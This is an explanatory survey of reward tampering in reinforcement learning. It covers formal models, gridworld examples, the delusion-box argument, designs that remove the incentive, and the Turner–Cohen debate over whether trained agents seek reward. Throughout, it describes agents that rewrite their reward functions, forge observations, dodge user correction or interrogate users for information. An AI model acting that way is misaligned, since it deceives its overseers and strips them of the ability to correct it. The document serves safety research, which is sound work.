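# When a capable planner would choose to tamper with its own reward

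## What reward tampering is and what is claimed about capable planners

Reward tampering is behaviour in which an artificial agent raises its reward by interfering with whatever produces that reward, instead of doing the task the reward stands for. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical feedback. Researchers have proved that tampering can be the highest-scoring option for an agent. Some also argue that a sufficiently capable agent, one that can foresee the consequences of its actions, would in fact tamper. The second claim needs much more support than the first, and most of the disagreement is about whether that support exists.

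### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an *agent*, usually a program, takes *actions* in some environment and receives a number, the *reward*, that depends on the results. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of surprising machine behaviour, gives the example of a household robot learning to put away a mug. The robot gets positive reward for bringing the mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. Nobody tells the robot how to move its arm. It tries different movements, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that led to high reward. According to The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, the pathologist William Thompson first posed the underlying problem in 1933, when he asked how to assign two untested treatments to a series of patients so as to cure the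 most.

An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick its next action, given what it has seen and done so far. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) judge a policy by the standard measure, the expected value of $\sum_k \gamma^k r_k$, where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. A reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now if $\gamma = 0.9$, and about nine tenths as much if $\gamma = 0.99$. The discount factor sets the agent's *horizon*, which is how far into the future it counts reward when it chooses. An *optimal policy* is one that no other policy beats on this measure.

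A *model-free* agent learns an estimate of how much reward each available action tends to bring and takes the action with the highest estimate. DQN, a program that outperformed people on most of a set of Atari video games, is of this type. A *planner* uses a model of the world to predict what various actions would lead to, and chooses based on those predictions. This difference matters for tampering because a model-free agent normally has to tamper by chance and receive the reward before it can learn to do it regularly, whereas a planner might work out the possibility in advance and succeed on the first attempt. Everitt and Hutter caution that the distinction is not sharp in theory, since a model-free agent may build an implicit model of its environment while learning its estimates.

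### Where the reward comes from

A real system needs some way to produce the reward that textbooks take as given. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) call this the *reward process*. It typically includes a reward function, which is a program that turns information about the world into a number, and a mechanism that collects the information. It may also include a way for people to update the function. The *observed reward* is the number the agent receives, and the *intended reward* is the number the designers would have wanted it to receive for what it did. Training optimizes the agent for observed reward, and the designers hope that this also increases the intended reward.

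A coding agent is a program that writes and runs software. In one setup, when the agent hands in its code, a test script runs the code on a set of test cases and writes a score between 0 and 1 to a file. That score is the agent's reward, and the script is on a machine the agent can access. The observed reward is the number in the file. The intended reward is the score the designers would give if they read the code carefully and knew exactly what they wanted from it. The reward process includes the script, the test cases, the file, the connection that carries the number back to the agent, and any engineer who revises the tests.

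### Gaming and tampering

Observed and intended reward can differ even when no one alters the reward process. Dharna and colleagues retell the case of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points for hitting targets along the course. Researchers used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean a well-run race. Their agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, catching fire, ramming other boats and going the wrong way. On average, it scored 20 percent higher than human players. The game counted points as designed. This is *reward gaming*, in which the agent exploits a badly chosen rule without altering the reward process. The coding agent would be gaming its reward if it submitted a program that recognised the test inputs and returned memorised answers.

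For a clear case of tampering, Everitt and colleagues built a small grid world. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and its observed reward at each step is

(diamond setting × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock setting × rocks in the goal area).

The designers want diamonds and no rocks, so the intended settings are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. But the settings are themselves squares on the grid, and an agent that steps on one flips it between −1 and +1. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, the intended reward is −1, but the observed reward is 3 if both squares are set to +1. An agent that maximises observed reward therefore sets both squares to +1 and then collects every diamond and rock it can. Unlike the boat, this agent changes how its points are counted.

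Gaming and tampering need different fixes. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for training agents on learned models of human judgement, treats gaming as solvable in principle by improving the reward model. Tampering may instead require stronger protection of the software, hardware and human feedback behind the reward. For example, improving the tests used to reward a coding agent doesn't help if the agent overwrites them.

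Some cases are hard to classify as either gaming or tampering. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object. People watched pairs of video clips and picked the one that looked closer to success, and the training system inferred the reward from their choices. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. This suggests gaming, because the software was unchanged and the camera worked normally, but it also suggests tampering, because the people giving feedback now had false information about whether the robot was holding anything.

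Everitt and colleagues ask whether the agent has changed the relationship between the facts that matter for the task and the reward function's input, beyond the variation the designers allowed for. They note that placing a picture in front of a camera would intuitively count as tampering, although the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. By that standard the robot probably did tamper. Dharna and colleagues nevertheless classify it as a case of an exploited reward function, and Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, cite it as an example of reward hacking as opposed to manipulation of the measurement. OpenAI's fix does not settle the question either, because the visual cues the team added so that the judges could estimate depth improved both the evidence and the judgement. The distinction is not sharp, but under either classification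 the robot learned the behaviour by trial and error. An agent can interfere with its reward without planning to, so a case like this is weak evidence about what planners would choose.

### Two kinds of tampering, and some looser words

Everitt and colleagues divide tampering by the part of the reward process it affects. In *reward function tampering*, the agent changes the function that computes its reward. The coding agent does this if it edits the last line of the test script to output 1 whatever the results. The category also includes tampering with the feedback that trains or corrects the function, such as by talking an engineer into deleting a sound test or by evading a correction. In one version of the grid world, the settings wrongly reward rocks at first, and visiting the user corrects them. An agent that walks around the user to keep the faulty settings has also tampered.

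In *reward-function input tampering*, the agent falsifies the inputs to the reward function without changing the function itself. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses the bug to appear to be at the destination, and stops driving. If the test script computes its score from a log of results, the coding agent could write a false log without changing the script.

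Other authors use different terms, such as "wireheading", and use them loosely. "Wireheading" goes back to experiments in the 1950s in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected food. Africa and Ting apply the word to any manipulation of the measurement process. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, reserves it for rewriting the source code of the reward function and lists feedback tampering and input tampering separately.

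The term "reward hacking" is even more ambiguous. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* uses it to cover both gaming and tampering, and Africa and Ting likewise treat wireheading as a subset of it. But the literature survey in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) groups reward hacking with reward gaming and specification gaming, and puts wireheading and reward tampering in a separate group. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define specification gaming as satisfying the literal wording of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, like a student who copies someone else's homework. A statement about reward hacking may therefore concern gaming, tampering, or both.

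### Three claims about capable agents

People who worry about tampering may be asserting any of three things, and it is easy to slide from one to the next.

One claim is that *tampering is the optimal policy*. This is a mathematical claim about the available actions and their rewards, and it does not depend on how any actual agent behaves. Africa and Ting prove it in a few lines for the case where a tampering action is always available and always earns the maximum reward, while honest work always earns less.

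Another claim is that *the agent has an incentive to tamper*. Everitt and colleagues define this more precisely using *instrumental goals*. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward. "Goal" here describes the agent's situation, not what the agent has noticed or wants.

An agent can have an incentive to tamper even when tampering is not optimal. Suppose the coding agent would need five rounds, scoring 0 in each, to break the lock on the test script, and would then score 1 every round. Honest work scores 0.8 a round. With no discounting, honest work totals 8 over a ten-round job and tampering totals 5. Over a hundred-round job, honest work totals 80 and tampering totals 95. Altering the script would raise the agent's later scores in both jobs, so the incentive exists in both, but tampering is the optimal policy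 only in the longer one.

The strongest claim is that *the agent would tamper*. This predicts how an actual system will behave, and it does not follow from either of the other claims, because trained agents often fail to learn the optimal policy. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* lists some of the reasons: the agent explores too little, the rewards are too sparse or badly scaled, or training stalls. The agent can then behave as though it were optimising a different reward function.

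Everitt and Hutter's analysis assumes ideal reasoners. They concede that practical agents rarely are ideal, but reply that any intelligent agent has an incentive to come closer to ideal reasoning, so the gap should narrow as agents improve. Everitt and colleagues add that people can see how such exploits would raise reward, and that there is no principled reason why an advanced learning system designed to maximise reward could not see it too. Both points have some force, but they concern how competently an agent pursues its goals, and whether reward is one of those goals is a separate question.

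Africa and Ting name three circumstances that favour tampering: the agent can influence the measurement, the influence lasts from round to round, and the manipulated reward stays above the honest one. All of these describe the agent's surroundings. A prediction that a planner would deliberately tamper also has to say something about the planner, and altogether it needs five conditions:

1. The agent chooses its actions for the reward they bring.
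2. It sees the reward signal as something its own actions could change.
3. It can discover the option of tampering, either by trying it or by working it out.
4. It has the access and the skill to carry the tampering through.
5. Tampering pays more than the task over the agent's horizon, after allowing for the effort and for the chance that someone notices.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) gives the best-known argument that a capable agent would tamper with its reward. The argument depends on all six of its stated assumptions about the agent and its surroundings, so its conclusion is no more secure than the weakest of them.

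## What the optimality result proves and leaves open

Textbook reinforcement learning assumes that the agent's actions can't change the reward function. They change only the state of the world, which the function turns into a number. Such a model can't represent reward tampering, so Everitt and colleagues (2019, revised 2021) first had to build a model in which the reward function is part of the world and the agent's actions can alter it.

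### A reward function inside the world

The starting point is a *Markov decision process*, the standard description of a decision problem that unfolds in steps. At step $t$ the world is in a state $S_t$, the agent takes an action $A_t$, and the probabilities for the next state depend only on those two. Everitt and colleagues then add the settings of the reward function as further variables. $\Theta_t$ stands for the settings in force at step $t$, and $\Theta_*$ for the settings the designers intended. The same formula $R$ turns a state and some settings into a number, which gives

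$$R_t = R(S_t;\Theta_t) \ \text{ (observed reward)}, \qquad R^*_t = R(S_t;\Theta_*) \ \text{ (intended reward)}.$$

The observed and intended rewards can differ only if the current settings differ from the intended ones. The settings at the next step depend on the current settings, the intended settings, the state and the agent's action, so the model covers both a user who corrects the settings and an agent that changes them. A standard agent follows the policy with the highest expected sum of observed rewards over the episode.

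Changing the reward function isn't always tampering, since the user may change it to correct it. Designers usually rely on certain conditions to keep the implemented function the same as the one they intended, for example that the agent will not edit the source code or distort the feedback. The paper defines tampering as influencing the function by breaking one of those conditions. Somebody therefore has to decide which part of the world counts as the reward function, and which ways of affecting it are not allowed, before the mathematics can be applied.

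### Finding incentives in a diagram

To analyse the model, Everitt and colleagues use *causal influence diagrams*. These are drawings of a decision problem in which squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it maximises, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow from one node to another means that the one can affect the other. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. In this model, arrows lead from the action at step 1 to the reward at step 2 along two routes:

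- $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$, where the agent gets reward by changing the world, for example by pushing a diamond into the goal area;
- $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$, where it gets reward by changing the settings.

The designers would like the agent to use only the route through $S_2$.

Influencing a variable can be an instrumental goal only if the agent can cause the change and the change would raise its observed reward. The first condition requires a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to the variable, and the second requires a path from the variable to a reward. Both paths exist for the settings $\Theta_2$, which is the basis of the paper's Claim 1 that a standard agent "may" have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function.

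### Rocks and diamonds, with the numbers

The gridworld with the two settings squares gives a definite result instead of this "may". The version with the user has one diamond and two rocks, and its settings start at +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. At every step, the agent receives the reward for each rock and diamond in the goal area.

An agent that lets the user correct it and then brings in the diamond observes a reward of 1 per step, which matches the intended reward. If it avoids the user and brings in both rocks, it observes 2 while the intended reward is −2. The most it can observe is again 3, which it gets by bringing in all three pieces with both settings at +1, and the intended reward is then −1. Reaching those settings takes one flip, of the diamond square before the user's correction or of the rock square after it. Unless the episode is very short, the extra 2 per step soon outweighs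 the extra walking.

The exact figures depend on the level. In the code for DeepMind's *ai safety gridworlds*, a collection of small test environments, the main level has three rocks and the settings start out correct. An agent that works honestly earns a reward of 1 per step, while one that tampers earns up to 4 but gets an intended reward of −2.

Agents do find this policy in practice, at least on a small grid. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter trained a standard agent in a variant where it could push a word that determined which objects gave reward, and it quickly discovered that pushing the word brought in more reward. An agent can find nearly everything in a world that small by chance, so the experiment confirms the calculation that tampering yields more reward but provides little evidence about what a planner would work out in advance.

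### The delusion box

An older argument concerns falsified inputs. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what extremely capable agents would do if they could rewrite their own observations. They modelled the agents on AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. Ring and Orseau placed a *delusion box* between the agent and the world. At each step the agent outputs an ordinary action and a small program, and the box applies the program to the incoming observation. Initially the program leaves observations unchanged.

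Ring and Orseau considered four types of agent, which differ in what they maximise.

For the *reinforcement-learning agent*, reward is a number between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of the observation. It can program the box to replace that number with 1. The agent may be unsure whether there is a box at all, so let $P$ be the probability it assigns to one, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects without using it. Trying the box is worth at least $P$. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, on the generous assumption that a world without a box would pay full reward. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

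$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If honest work yields an average reward of 0.5, the agent has to be about 67 percent sure of the box, and this rises to about 91 percent if the average reward is 0.9.

The *goal-seeking agent* gets a payoff once, when its observations match a goal, and the payoff halves with every step of delay. Forging the right observations is usually quicker than bringing them about honestly. If forging takes one step and the honest method takes six, the box has the higher expected payoff when $P$ exceeds $2^{1-6}$, or about 3 percent.

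The *prediction-seeking agent* scores when it correctly predicts its next observation. It programs the box to produce something easy to predict.

The *knowledge-seeking agent* is the exception. It tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can, and observations it wrote itself rule out very few. Ring and Orseau conclude that the optimal agent of this type will not consistently use the box.

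All three agents that use the box have a payoff that depends on the observations themselves, so a forged observation is as good as a genuine one. The reinforcement-learning agent can still see the world, because it needs to replace only the reward and can leave the rest of each observation intact, while the other two have to overwrite what they would otherwise see. Everitt and colleagues similarly note that if an agent and its reward function share a camera, faking the picture deprives the agent of information it may need, which weakens the incentive to tamper. With separate cameras, the agent can fake the reward function's picture without losing that information.

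Ring and Orseau then let the environment alter the agent's code. In a simplified case, where the code can only stay intact or turn into a useless program, the optimal reward-maximiser with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent that aims only to keep its code intact. It already gets the maximum reward at every step, so it can lose reward only by losing the program that keeps the box running.

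Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that none of this depends on AIXI in particular. It does depend on the agent knowing about the box. Ring and Orseau make a good case that an agent convinced the box exists would use it, but they assume the discovery, stating in a footnote that the agent has already explored and that its estimate of $P$ is "as high as needed". They also call their results statements and arguments rather than theorems and proofs.

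### From "may" to "would"

Everitt and colleagues list one exception to Claim 1. If the reward function already gives the maximum in every state, the agent has nothing to gain by changing it. There are also less extreme exceptions, such as a grid with one diamond, no rocks and correct settings. Every arrow in the diagram is still there, because stepping on a square still changes a setting and the diamond setting still affects the reward. But flipping a setting can't raise the reward, so the agent has no incentive to do it.

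An arrow in a diagram means only that one thing *can* depend on another. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) proves that if a diagram has no route from the decision through a variable to the payoff, then no model that fits the diagram contains an incentive to control that variable. *Agent Incentives* (2021) proves that if there is such a route, the incentive exists in at least one model that fits, but not necessarily in all of them. The proof constructs such a model by making each variable on the route a copy of the one before it, so that the agent's choice determines the payoff. Both proofs cover diagrams with a single decision. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive, but establishing that one exists requires a model with specific numbers, such as the gridworld.

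Papers often assume how much reward tampering would yield. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents, includes a grid with a tile that lets the agent replace every reward with the largest integer that JavaScript handles safely, around $10^{16}$. It describes tampering as "almost by definition" the rational choice for a reward-maximiser, which follows almost directly from a reward that large. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, assumes an action that permanently sets the reward to more than twice the highest legitimate one. If the action takes one step that earns no reward, doubling the reward afterwards makes up for the loss whenever the discount factor is at least one half. These results are correct, but anyone who wants to apply them to a real system has to show that tampering with it would increase the reward on a similar scale.

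Even when an agent certainly has an incentive to control an outcome, it may not intend to bring that outcome about. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention and incentive separately, although the same routes in a diagram are necessary for both. Everitt and colleagues explicitly leave open what sort of agent could act on the incentives they find. They expect these incentives to matter mainly for systems capable enough to use them. Such systems may or may not need advanced causal reasoning, and they quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that competence often precedes comprehension.

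An optimal policy may also be one that no realistic search would find. Suppose that a twenty-character password protects the coding agent's test script, and that the analyst's model treats the environment as known. One candidate policy types the correct password on the first attempt. If access to the script is valuable enough, that policy is optimal, but an agent without the password could follow it only by luck. The analyst can model the agent's ignorance by hiding the password from it, but that may change which policy is optimal. Ring and Orseau use incomputable agents because only those are guaranteed to find the optimal strategy. Everitt and Hutter, in their 2018 report, call the optimal policy "a good indication" of what an agent will strive towards, but warn against reading too much into such results for agents built from neural networks.

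### When the optimum is a poor guide

A trained agent can miss an optimal tampering policy and simply do its job. It can also do far worse than the optimum. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gives an example in which the optimal behaviour is known fairly precisely. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the reward for finishing, it has three internal "needs" that build up over time, and it gets reward for relieving them. Each need starts at 0.5, and the total pressure $D$ is the sum of their squares, so $D_0 = 0.75$. The extra reward at each step is the fall in pressure, $D_t - D_{t+1}$. Added up over an episode, the terms in the middle cancel:

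$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - D_T \le 0.75.$$

Metoyer then gave the agent a tampering action that resets all three needs to zero. The reset cannot raise the total above 0.75, so an agent that never reaches the goal can earn no more than that. In the settings where agents had the reset, Metoyer found a route on each of 200 sampled layouts that used it once or twice, reached the goal and returned at least 1.46. The optimal policy therefore tampers a little but still reaches the goal. In a simplified grid, tampering improved the best achievable return by less than 0.05.

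The trained agents behaved quite differently from the optimal policy. 71 of 80 training runs learned to solve the task without the tampering action, but only 2 of 80 did when it was available, and the policies in that condition stayed close to random. In one configuration, a penalty of 0.1 per press was enough for every run to learn the task. Someone who had only calculated the optimal policy would have expected a harmless quirk. These agents learned by trial and error and did no planning, so the experiment can't settle how a planner would behave. It does show that an agent's learned behavior can differ from the optimal policy in either direction, even in a toy problem with a tiny incentive.

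### Changing what the agent maximises

So far the agent has maximised the reward it will observe in the future. With a small change to that objective, the incentive to tamper with the function largely disappears. A standard agent at step $k$ scores a plan by

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t),$$

where each future state gets its score from the settings in force at the time. The alternative is

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k),$$

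where every future state gets its score from the settings in force *now*. Everitt and colleagues call this *current-reward-function optimisation*. They trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it in 2007 for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code.

Suppose the rock and diamond settings are correct, at −1 and +1. The plan "flip the rock square, then bring in everything" is worth 3 per step to a standard agent. An agent that uses the present settings scores the same plan at 1 − 2 = −1, because it still counts each rock as −1 after the flip. Bringing in only the diamond scores 1, so it does that instead. When Everitt, Kumar and Hutter trained a simple agent of this kind in their word-pushing grid, it left the word alone. It collected less reward than the standard agent but was much better at gathering diamonds.

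*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the same approach using a box that issues rewards. An agent told to get high output from the box has a reason to hack it. If the agent instead uses the current box to score the predicted outcome of each plan, a plan to hack the box scores poorly. Demski and Garrabrant say that an advanced agent will work against the many other ways of trying to stop it from tampering, whereas this approach makes the problem vanish. They think the remaining difficulty is specifying the goal. An agent whose goal is to satisfy human preferences could still have a reason to change those preferences, for example with a drug that makes people care only about the drug.

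In this design, if the settings change during the episode, the agent's objective changes too, so it may spend ten steps bringing rocks in and the next ten taking them out. Everitt and colleagues call this *time-inconsistency*. The agent's behaviour depends on whether it accounts for such changes when planning.

A *time-inconsistency-considering* agent predicts that its later actions will follow the later settings. In the original grid, the settings wrongly favour rocks. If the agent passes the user, it will go on to collect the diamond, which is worth −1 per step by its present settings. It walks around the user instead, because it can then bring in two rocks, worth 2. Claim 2 in the paper is that the only instrumental goal such an agent may have for its reward function is to preserve it. This is welcome if the function is right, but if it is wrong, the agent resists correction, which is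 itself tampering.

Claim 2 needs three assumptions:

- The reward function is *private*: it has no direct effect on the rest of the world. Otherwise the agent might alter it to convince others that it will cooperate.
- It is *uninformative* about how the world will develop. Otherwise the agent might alter it to learn something from the user's reaction.
- It is *state-based*: it scores states of the world and gives no credit for what the settings themselves are.

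A *time-inconsistency-ignoring* agent plans as though it will carry out its current plan to the end. It expects to collect rocks whether it walks past the user or around them, so the only difference it sees is that the detour takes longer. In the paper's grid, the user stands next to the agent's starting square. The agent walks past, the user corrects its settings, and at the next step the agent makes a new plan to collect diamonds. Claim 3 is that such agents have no instrumental goal to influence the reward function, provided it is private and state-based.

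Indifference has drawbacks, though. This agent ends up with the diamond because the user is on its way. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go there and would collect rocks. It would also have no reason to avoid a settings square that lay on the shortest path, and Everitt, Kumar and Hutter mention that their agent might push the word by accident. Designers have to choose between an agent that protects its reward function from accidents and one that lets people change it.

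*The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a parallel 2016 result about agents that can modify themselves. Self-modification is harmless if the agent judges possible futures by its current utility function, but dangerous if it judges each future by the utility function it would have by then. It is also a risk if the agent ignores the possibility of modifying itself, because the agent is then indifferent to whether it does.

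### Learning a reward function it cannot influence

An agent could also plan for corrections without resisting them. *Uninfluenceable learning* aims at this by ensuring that the agent's actions don't affect the reward function it expects to end up with.

The argument uses another rule for reading the diagrams. If every route from a variable to the reward passes through the agent's own later actions, the variable is useful only as information for choosing those actions, so the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. For example, a bug report meets this condition if it affects a coding agent's score only through the edits the agent makes after reading it.

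In *direct learning*, the agent maximises the intended reward $R(S_t;\Theta_*)$ without observing it, and treats what the user says and does as evidence about $\Theta_*$. Forging a correction would be pointless, because the forgery would provide no evidence about what the user intended. Everitt and colleagues adapt their three assumptions to the user's feedback: it has no direct effect on the world, it carries no information about how the world will develop, and the rewards do not depend on it. Claim 4 is that, under these assumptions, the agent's only possible instrumental goal for the feedback is to make it more informative about the intended reward function. In the gridworld, an agent that trusts the user goes to the user as soon as it can and then gathers diamonds.

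The weak point is how the agent interprets the evidence. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it cannot learn from experience how feedback relates to that reward, and the designers have to specify the relationship in advance. If they get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

A *counterfactual* agent avoids having to specify this. The designers pick a fixed, harmless policy, and the agent optimises the reward function that *would have* resulted had it followed that policy. In the gridworld, the harmless policy might be to go to the user and stay there. The agent has learned how the user makes corrections, so it predicts that this policy would have led to settings that favour diamonds, and it gathers diamonds. Under the same three assumptions as Claim 2, the agent's only possible incentive to influence the actual settings is to make them more informative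 about the hypothetical ones (Claim 5). It may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made in the hypothetical case.

With one diamond, two rocks and settings that start out wrong, the five agents compare as follows. Rewards are per step, once the pieces are in place.

| What the agent maximises | What it does | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future observed reward | Gets both settings to +1, collects everything | 3 | −1 |
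| Reward by present settings, considering time-inconsistency | Avoids the user, collects rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Reward by present settings, ignoring time-inconsistency | Passes the user, collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Intended reward, learned directly | Seeks out the user, collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Reward by counterfactual settings | Predicts the correction, collects the diamond | 1 if the user has corrected the settings, otherwise −1 | 1 |

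The agent that produces the worst result for the designers never touches a settings square. The counterfactual agent might do exactly what the designers wanted while observing a negative reward.

Both forms of uninfluenceable learning can still leave the agent with an incentive to gather information, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it might do so by forcibly interrogating the user. Both can also take a lot of computation. They suggest a combined design, in which the agent learns the intended reward function but plans as if nobody would change the learning process, so that people can switch the learning off if it goes wrong.

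None of this protects the inputs, because an agent that applies today's reward function to tomorrow's observations still gains by forging those observations. Ring and Orseau note that Schmidhuber's design would not keep an agent out of the delusion box. To address this problem, Everitt and colleagues use Hibbard's idea of computing reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from its sensor readings. An agent that has taped a picture of a diamond over its camera knows that there is no diamond, and a reward function with access to that knowledge can withhold the reward. This works only if the function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly and the observations at least sometimes reveal how the task is going.

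All of these designs also require that the designers decide what the agent maximises. Everitt and colleagues set aside the possibility that training produces a model with some other objective, so their result applies to a trained neural network only if the network maximises its future observed reward.

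## Condition one: the agent chooses actions for the reward they bring

Training a network with reward does not guarantee that it will aim at reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, is the best-known statement of this point. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. For example, a robot that gets reward for putting trash in a bin is a reward optimizer if it would rather press a button that delivers the reward, and leave the trash on the floor, than clean the room without reward. Turner argues that reinforcement learning will mostly not produce reward optimizers, and that anyone whose worry about tampering assumes otherwise needs a further argument.

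### What reward does to a network

The argument starts with the mechanics of training. Turner has in mind *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust a network directly so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest, an action $A_t$ in state $S_t$ changes the network's weights $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t).$$

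Here $\pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)$ is the probability the network gave that action, $G_t$ is the discounted reward from that step on, and $\alpha$ is a small constant. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction to move the weights to make the action more probable, and $G_t$ determines how far they move. Reward has no other role in the formula. The method works even if the network never receives the reward as an input and has no internal representation of it.

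Turner therefore describes reward as strengthening the thinking that led to it. When someone enjoys a slice of pizza with friends, their brain strengthens thoughts such as "the pizza shop is nearby". He amended the essay in November 2022 because reward does not always strengthen the computation that came before it. In the amended version, he claims only that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation, which is enough for the rest of the argument.

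While the robot puts trash away, it is probably processing information about trash, bins and its own arm, so training strengthens those computations. Training strengthens a thought about reward only if that thought was already influencing the robot's choice. Turner compares reward with the colour of the walls. A robot that works in a blue room sees blue walls whenever it succeeds, but nobody expects it to start cleaning in order to see blue walls.

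Turner disputes the argument that training should produce agents that want reward because it selects for high reward. His counterexample is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes without making them want that above all else. He adds that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. Suppose an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training would not favour an agent that seeks reward over one that seeks the goal or red things.

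Turner expects that by the time an agent is clever enough to understand the reward button, training will have given it some other aim, such as putting trash in bins. The agent can predict that pressing the button would reinforce button-pressing until it no longer put trash away. That outcome is bad by its current aims, so it leaves the button alone, much as a person who loves their dogs might refuse a drug that would make them stop caring about them. An agent that scores future states by its current reward function reasons the same way, but in this case no designer built the agent to do so.

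In a remark that Turner quotes in a footnote, Quintin Pope says that an agent that doesn't care about reward would probably still want control of the button, to stop people from using it to change the agent's values. The agent would then be interfering with the reward process for a reason other than reward.

### What Turner exempts and concedes

In 2023 Turner added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, including REINFORCE and the widely used PPO. He thinks the main lessons extend to algorithms that plan with a model, but he allows that the choice of algorithm might matter and that some algorithm may well produce reward optimizers. He accepts that AIXI would tamper, since it is defined to maximise reward, but he knows of no reason to think real training leads to anything like AIXI.

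Turner also expects intelligent agents to develop some weaker, secondary desire for reward, as people seem to. He suspects that most people would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. That choice defines a reward optimizer, although he says he does not know how pleasure relates to reward in the brain.

Turner's most important exemption is for language models. He wrote in the essay that starting from a pretrained language model changes which computations training can strengthen, and that he had not analysed this case. A network with random weights has no computations about reward, but a language model has been trained on text about unit tests, exam marking and reinforcement learning before it receives its first reward. In 2025 he conceded that he had not understood this in 2022, that training on human feedback may well strengthen computations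 about reward, and that whether it does is an empirical question.

Turner shows that a network doesn't necessarily want reward just because reward trained it, but he doesn't show that trained networks lack this desire. Whether a network wants reward depends on what it was already computing when the rewards arrived, and his original assumption about this looks wrong for language models.

### Agents that have to find out what their goal is

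Michael Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued in 2022 that advanced agents will tamper. Cohen answers Turner in an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He suggests dropping the word "reward" and considering an agent that keeps being put into unfamiliar video games. At the start of each game, the agent has to work out what counts as success, which it can do only by treating some observation, such as the score on the screen, as information about what to aim for. That observation arrives through a physical process that the agent might be able to interfere with. A chatbot that occasionally hears "perfect, that's great" is in the same position if it takes those words as its sign of success, because it could interfere with what the microphone picks up.

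Even a model-free method can produce an agent of this kind. In a simple task with two levers, only the left one gives a reward at first, and the levers occasionally swap. If REINFORCE trains a simple network without memory, the network learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it after a swap, until further training slowly changes its weights. If the network instead has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, then after training on many swaps it pulls the wrong lever a few times, gets no reward, and switches, even though its weights no longer change. The update rule is the same in both cases, but only the network with memory has learned to use the rewards it receives to choose its next actions.

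This shows that policy-gradient training can produce agents that track reward, contrary to what a reader might take Turner to mean. It does not yet show that such an agent would tamper, as Cohen's argument requires. An agent can treat an observation as evidence of its goal without having that observation as its goal. The direct-learning agents of Everitt and colleagues, for example, treat everything the user says as evidence about the intended reward, so they gain nothing by forging that evidence. The network with the levers would behave the same way in training whether it was aiming at the reward or at whichever lever currently works.

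Cohen accepts that an agent might care only about the task. He says such an agent "believes" that reward comes from winning at chess, where others would say that it just wants to win at chess, and he treats the two descriptions as equivalent. But he thinks this would take an enormous built-in bias towards one explanation of the reward, and that such a bias would make the agent less capable. If a game has always put the star on the right and then moves it to the left, a good agent tries one explanation and corrects itself if the reward doesn't come.

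He also argues, more bluntly, that no system will get far more reward than any person could unless it tries to. He responds to the comparison with evolution by arguing that evolution is slow and adapts only to what actually happens. Sperm banks have not existed long enough for evolution to adapt people to them. A training algorithm with a model of the world could simulate sperm banks, or their equivalent, and correct the agent in advance. But he grants that if selection is poor, with long gaps between updates, the result may not be a reward maximiser in any meaningful sense.

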